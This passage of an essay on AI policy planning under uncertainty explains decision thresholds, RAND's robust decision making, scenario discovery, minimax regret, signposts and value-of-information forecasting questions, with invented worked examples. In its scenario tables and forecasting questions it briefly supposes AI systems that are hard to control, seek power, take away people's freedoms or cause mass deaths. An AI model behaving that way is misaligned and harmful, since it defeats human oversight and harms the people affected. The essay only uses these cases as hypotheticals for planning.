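None of these studies used scenarios about AI, and most participants were students or people planning for familiar kinds of change. A freight expert reading about a future with twice as much trade has seen trade grow before, but nobody has seen AI take over AI research. In this respect, a reader of a superintelligence story is more like the undergraduates forecasting Chicago's murder rate than the MBA students forecasting profit margins. If familiarity explains why the two groups reacted differently, AI scenarios are more likely to increase their readers' overconfidence than to reduce it. That is a lot to infer from two student experiments, but it is consistent with the research on vivid stories and probability.

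The finding about single scenarios probably applies to AI too, because nothing about it seems specific to freight. An official who has read only *AI 2027* may come to favour measures that would help in a race with China, such as protecting AI models from theft. One who has read only Christiano's story of slow decline may care more about how governments measure success. The transport workshops suggest that having people judge the same list of measures in several futures and comparing the answers would be a simple precaution.

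Most people who encounter AI scenarios read them alone, but the research is largely about workshops. Frith and Tapinos deliberately exclude managers who only read a report of someone else's scenarios. According to the European Environment Agency, benefits such as greater awareness often come more from developing the scenarios than from the published result. The existing evidence, which is weak, therefore applies more to exercises like *Intelligence Rising* than to published stories.

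The agency also reports that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they can do nothing about. This supports Saffron Huang's complaint that *AI 2027* should have come out together with its recommendations. A minister who can't see what to do about a misaligned AI may dismiss the scenario as science fiction.

Shell's planners could settle much of their argument before they began writing, by looking up each oil exporter's reserves and estimating how much money it could spend. Writers about AI mostly lack such figures. AI does have some predetermined elements, such as data centres already under construction, which will supply more computing power within a few years. But there is no equivalent figure for whether AI research will speed itself up, since estimates fall on both sides of the threshold at which it would.

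Most of Shell's managers could also wait for proof, because the company was still able to adapt after the embargo convinced them. If a government waits for an equally convincing event before it acts on AI, that event may leave it unable to respond.

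## How can an unreliable model still guide a choice?

People who can't wait for proof about AI have to act on weaker evidence. In 2025, two writers disagreed about whether a model like the one behind *AI 2027* is good enough to act on. titotal, who had found serious errors in that model, had nothing against crude toy models as an intellectual exercise but objected to people "basing life decisions on them". titotal advised readers to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that would backfire if they turned out to be badly wrong.

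*The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticism but not the advice. It argues that doing nothing is also a bet, because someone who stays in the same job is relying on an unstated model in which life goes on as usual. It cites people who changed careers, saved more, or put off children, doctorates and house purchases because of *AI 2027*, and describes these choices as reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage. That is true of most of them, though delaying children by a few years can leave some people unable to have them.

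The author also doubted that robust plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might go straight into state politics or ally with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first. A compromise between the two could work badly on either timeline.

### How accurate does a model have to be?

Suppose a government can spend 10 units of money on precautions. They avert a loss of 100 if transformative AI arrives within five years, and achieve nothing if it doesn't. If p is the probability that AI arrives in that time, acting pays when p × 100 is greater than 10, so the threshold is 10%. More generally:

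threshold probability = cost of acting ÷ loss averted

| Probability that AI arrives soon | Average gain from acting |
|---|---|
| 5% | −5 |
| 15% | +5 |
| 20% | +10 |
| 60% | +50 |

A model that can't distinguish a probability of 20% from one of 60% is a poor forecasting tool, but it settles this decision, because the government should act in either case. A more precise model that can't distinguish 5% from 15% doesn't settle it, because the government should act only if the figure is 15%. Better forecasting is then worth paying for. If 5% and 15% are equally credible, acting gains nothing on average, but a government that found out which was right before deciding would gain 5 half the time, so the answer is worth 2.5 to it. Finding out whether the probability is 20% or 60% is worth nothing, at least for this decision, because the government would act anyway.

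When the *AI 2027* forecasters corrected their simpler method, its estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A government that would act on a 10% chance could have ignored the correction, since both estimates were above that threshold. The correction might matter to a student deciding what to do with the next few years. The payoffs below are invented.

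| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave university and work on AI policy now | 10 | 2 |
| Finish a doctorate first | 1 | 8 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 |

Leaving is best if the chance that AI arrives soon is above 40%, and finishing the doctorate is best if it is below that. Doing some of each is never best. This supports the claim that a good robust plan may not exist. It also supports titotal, because the correction from 55% to 30% would reverse the student's decision. The model's errors matter more when the best plans for early and late arrival are opposites. Unlike the student, a large group can do both, with some people leaving and others finishing.

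The threshold calculation also depends on how well the precautions work, which nobody has measured for most AI precautions. If they avert only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%. A claim that the probability is at least 20% also needs support, and titotal complained that the model supplied very little. A flawed model can be worse than none if it makes people more confident in a bad choice. One commenter on the dispute gave the example of "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics paper that supporters of spending cuts in Europe relied on in the 2010s. Its case looked much weaker after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error.

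### Testing a plan against many versions of a model

A similar argument took place at the RAND Corporation in 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands to fight the Argentine forces there. Some of RAND's researchers distrusted its combat simulations and challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what the insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

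Researchers at RAND later developed a method called robust decision making, which uses a model to look for weaknesses in a plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replace the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

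1. Decision-makers and analysts set out the goals, the options and the uncertainties.
2. The analysts run a model many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the runs in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Everyone weighs the trade-offs, improves the plan and starts again, until they settle on one that holds up well.

In the third step, called scenario discovery, planners test a plan first and draw their scenarios from the results. Each scenario describes conditions under which the plan fails. Most planners work in the opposite order, writing their scenarios first and then testing a plan against them. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied scenario discovery to water management in California.

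The coding-uplift model is simple enough to show how this works. Suppose a government needs 18 months to train inspectors for AI companies, and the plan fails if Automated Coder arrives first. Suppose also that today's uplift could be 1.2, 2 or 3, the doubling time could be three, five or seven months, and the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives could be 10, 20 or 32. Combining these values gives 27 versions of the model, and the plan fails in 11 of them.

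OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to planning software, defines two measures analysts use to judge a description of the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and density is the share of runs fitting the description that are failures.

| Description | Runs that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift is at least 2 today and AI's contribution doubles every three months | 6 | 6 | 55% | 100% |
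| Uplift is at least 2 today and AI's contribution doubles every five months or faster | 12 | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| Uplift is at least 2 today | 18 | 10 | 91% | 56% |

The narrowest description gives no false alarms but misses almost half of the failures. The broadest covers nearly all of them but also includes eight runs in which the plan works. The middle one is probably the most useful. It doesn't include the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives, so the government can see when its plan is in danger without first deciding what counts as full automation.

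With more inputs, analysts need a computer to find the descriptions. The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims the range of one input at a time, so that failures make up a growing share of the runs left. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates it on 882 runs, 89 of which are of interest. The first description found fits 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it restricts six inputs at once, which makes it hard to explain to a minister. The algorithm also tends to overfit, meaning that it picks up chance patterns in the sample, and it can miss a better description. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) proposes testing each restriction for statistical significance and searching a wider set of descriptions.

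An early application of robust decision making shows how it can help people who disagree about the future. In 2000 Robalino and Lempert compared using carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology separately, together or not at all. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 scenarios that all matched economic history from 1950 to 2000 but led to very different emissions by the mid-21st century. Taxes alone worked best if clean technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise the combination was better, and where it wasn't best, it was only slightly worse. Someone unsure about both conditions therefore had a good reason to choose the combination.

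### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret also compares choices by how far each falls short of the best one. A choice's regret in a scenario is how much less it yields than the best choice for that scenario. The minimax-regret choice is the one whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

The following example compares three AI policies. A government can wait, build capacity (by hiring experts, testing AI models and preparing emergency powers) or impose strict limits on AI development now. The numbers are illustrative and range from 0 (a disaster) to 100 (an excellent outcome).

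| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress is steady | Fast takeoff, AI easy to control | Fast takeoff, AI hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 75 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Impose strict limits | 60 | 50 | 45 | 70 |

The best results in the four scenarios are 80, 80, 90 and 70. Subtracting each policy's results from these gives the regrets.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress is steady | Fast takeoff, AI easy to control | Fast takeoff, AI hard to control | Largest regret |
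|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 0 | 10 | 30 | **30** |
| Impose strict limits | 20 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Building capacity is the minimax-regret choice, although it is best in only one of the four scenarios. Another rule, max-min, picks the policy whose worst result is highest. That policy is strict limits, whose worst result is 45, compared with 40 for building capacity. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes max-min as often too conservative.

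Neither rule uses probabilities, but rough ones are a useful check. If the three other scenarios are equally likely, building capacity has the best average result whenever the chance of a fast takeoff with hard-to-control AI is between 4% and 47%. A model could therefore support that choice even if it could only place the probability somewhere in that range.

One weakness of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an official proposes nationalising every AI company, which would score 95 if AI is hard to control and 20 in the other three scenarios. The rule rejects this policy because its largest regret is 70. But the policy raises the best score in the hard-to-control scenario from 70 to 95, which raises the largest regret for building capacity from 30 to 55. Strict limits now have the smallest maximum regret, which is still 45. Whoever lists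 the options can therefore influence the outcome, and so can whoever chooses the scenarios. Without the hard-to-control scenario, for example, waiting would tie with building capacity.

### Robust policies for AI

RAND has begun to apply this way of thinking to AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They rate specific timeline predictions as weak signals, and trends in computing power and investment as strong ones. They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do. Such planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it would be so serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

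Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking trends in capability and setting up forums for international coordination. Strict safety rules in the near term assume that AI will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it won't. They also suggest that governments base security measures on what AI can do in tests before companies release it, and continue to support research whatever the forecasts say. Governments can wait for observed job losses before helping workers, but only if they have already built the programmes, which takes years.

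The review gives two reasons for caution about the argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. First, if the possible loss is large enough, the probability needed to justify preparing falls almost to zero, and the argument can justify nearly any spending. Second, the harms of premature rules are easy to overlook. Such rules can favour large companies over small ones, and the research they prevent can't be counted.

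The list of robust policies is sensible but less demanding than it looks, because few people object to measures such as hiring experts. The hard decisions, such as whether to limit training runs, mostly depend on timelines. For those, the advice is to state the assumptions and reassess them as evidence comes in.

Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI scenarios, proposes a more explicit test for strategies meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Researchers would check each strategy against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how people could avoid one. In a theory of victory, the yearly risk has to keep falling, because even a constant 1% risk per year adds up to about 63% over a century.

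The number of scenarios is a practical obstacle. Three timelines and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine combinations, which a person can work through. But Convergence Analysis cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. Looking at one factor at a time is easier, but it misses how the factors interact. For example, someone might prefer AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if making AI safe turns out to be easy. Researchers also disagree about which threats could end in an existential catastrophe. They have written much less about theories of victory than about threats.

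### Signposts

A plan that depends on uncertain assumptions needs a way to show when they are failing. RAND developed a method for this, assumption-based planning, to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners look for assumptions that might well be wrong and would make the plan fail if they were. For each one, they can try to make it more likely to hold, prepare for its failure, and choose signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that indicate whether the assumption is holding. For the plan to train inspectors in 18 months, one signpost would be two measurements of uplift showing that AI's contribution had doubled in less than five months.

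Signposts make waiting more attractive only if they give warning in time. Suppose acting now costs 10, acting after a warning costs 15, and AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon and causing a loss of 100 if nobody has prepared. Suppose also that there are no false warnings. If the warning always comes in time, waiting costs 3 on average. If it comes in time in only half the cases, waiting costs 11.5 on average, which is more than acting now. Waiting is the better choice only if the warning comes in time in at least 59% of cases.

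Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts that should make planners revise their assumptions about longer timelines. One is that AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI had not clearly reached the first by November 2026, when the longest time horizon METR reported was 27 hours. The second is hard for outsiders to check, because AI companies hold most of the data.

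They also warn against treating signposts as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them. This account is fair, but it is also a reason to commit to something. If officials promise only to reassess, they can reassess after every signpost and never act. A modest commitment, such as a public hearing within 30 days, would avoid both problems.

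*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, connects signposts more closely to scenarios. In this method, planners turn the assumptions behind their scenarios into forecasting questions and revisit the scenarios when an answer contradicts an assumption.

### Finding questions that would change minds

Planners could list hundreds of things to watch, so they need a way to choose among them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events would change that estimate a lot. Each event becomes a branching point in a tree, with one probability of extinction if it happens and another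 if it doesn't. The researchers turned the responses into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their views.

A question is good only if either answer could surprise people. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and considers two signposts.

| | Signpost A | Signpost B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 1% |
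| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 14% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 6% | 9.5% |
| Average change in the forecast | 4 points | 1 point |

Signpost B is more dramatic, but the forecaster would learn more on average by watching signpost A. McCaslin and colleagues apply the same logic in a more elaborate measure, the value of information, which they express as a percentage of the maximum possible.

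| Question | Where it came from | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away basic freedoms from part of a country's population by 2030, for example by freezing assets or blocking votes? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
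| Do developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does a project to align superintelligent AI succeed? | Forecasting platform | 0.28% |
| Does AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |

Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison is a little unfair, because people don't choose questions on those platforms for what they reveal about extinction. Only eight people made the estimates. Even the best question has a value of about 6%, so no single event on the list would settle the argument about AI risk. The measure is also based on how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. The institute proposes to check this when questions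 start to resolve in 2030. In the meantime, the public can forecast ten AI risk questions through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

The same signpost can also be taken as a sign of higher or lower risk. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had taken away people's freedoms by 2030 than if they hadn't. A reader asked why, since such a warning might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not have expected a strong response to this kind of event. In another of its studies, a group of worried participants said that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would *lower* their estimates of the risk. Planners should therefore write down what they think a signpost would mean before it appears.

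### When every version shares a mistake

Running a model thousands of times tests only the assumptions that change between runs. In all 27 versions of the uplift model, AI's contribution doubles at a steady rate. None includes a stall, a sudden jump, or companies refusing to let the inspectors in. Any of these could make the plan fail, and the 11 failures don't account for them.

Running a model more times doesn't correct for a false assumption that all the runs share. Suppose a plan succeeds in all of 1,000 runs, but there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case the plan would fail half the time. The real chance of failure is then 10%, and it would still be 10% after a million runs.

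The main results of Cotra's biological anchors model used a single rate of algorithmic progress, which was much too low. Her aggressive and conservative settings gave median dates for transformative AI of 2040 and 2090. A plan that worked for every date in that range would have seemed robust but could still have come too late.

The share of runs in which a plan fails is not a probability either. The plan to train inspectors fails in 41% of the 27 versions. Adding a doubling time of nine months creates nine more versions, and the plan succeeds in all of them, so the share falls to 31% even though nothing about the world has changed.

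One remedy is to vary the structure of the model as well as its inputs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It finds the best policy for each of 100 model structures, tests every policy in every structure, and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. AI researchers could do something similar with the model of a software intelligence explosion by including versions in which extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power. This method still covers only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

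Outside critics who don't share the modellers' background might notice what the modellers missed. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in economists, historians of technology and others, because forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social networks and may make the same errors. Their own review largely assumes that current trends in AI investment and progress will continue, and they acknowledge that they don't develop a scenario in which progress stalls for a long time. They used language models from three companies to write most of the first draft and checked it with shared blind spots in mind.

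A planner can at least ask what would happen if the common assumption were wrong. For the inspection plan, the planner would ask what the inspectors would do if AI progress stalled for ten years, and what the government would do if Automated Coder arrived next month. If the inspectors would still have useful work in a stall, such as checking the security of existing AI systems, the plan doesn't depend on the model being right about whether progress stalls. If the government doesn't know what it would do next month, it needs a second plan, such as emergency powers it could use before the inspectors are ready.
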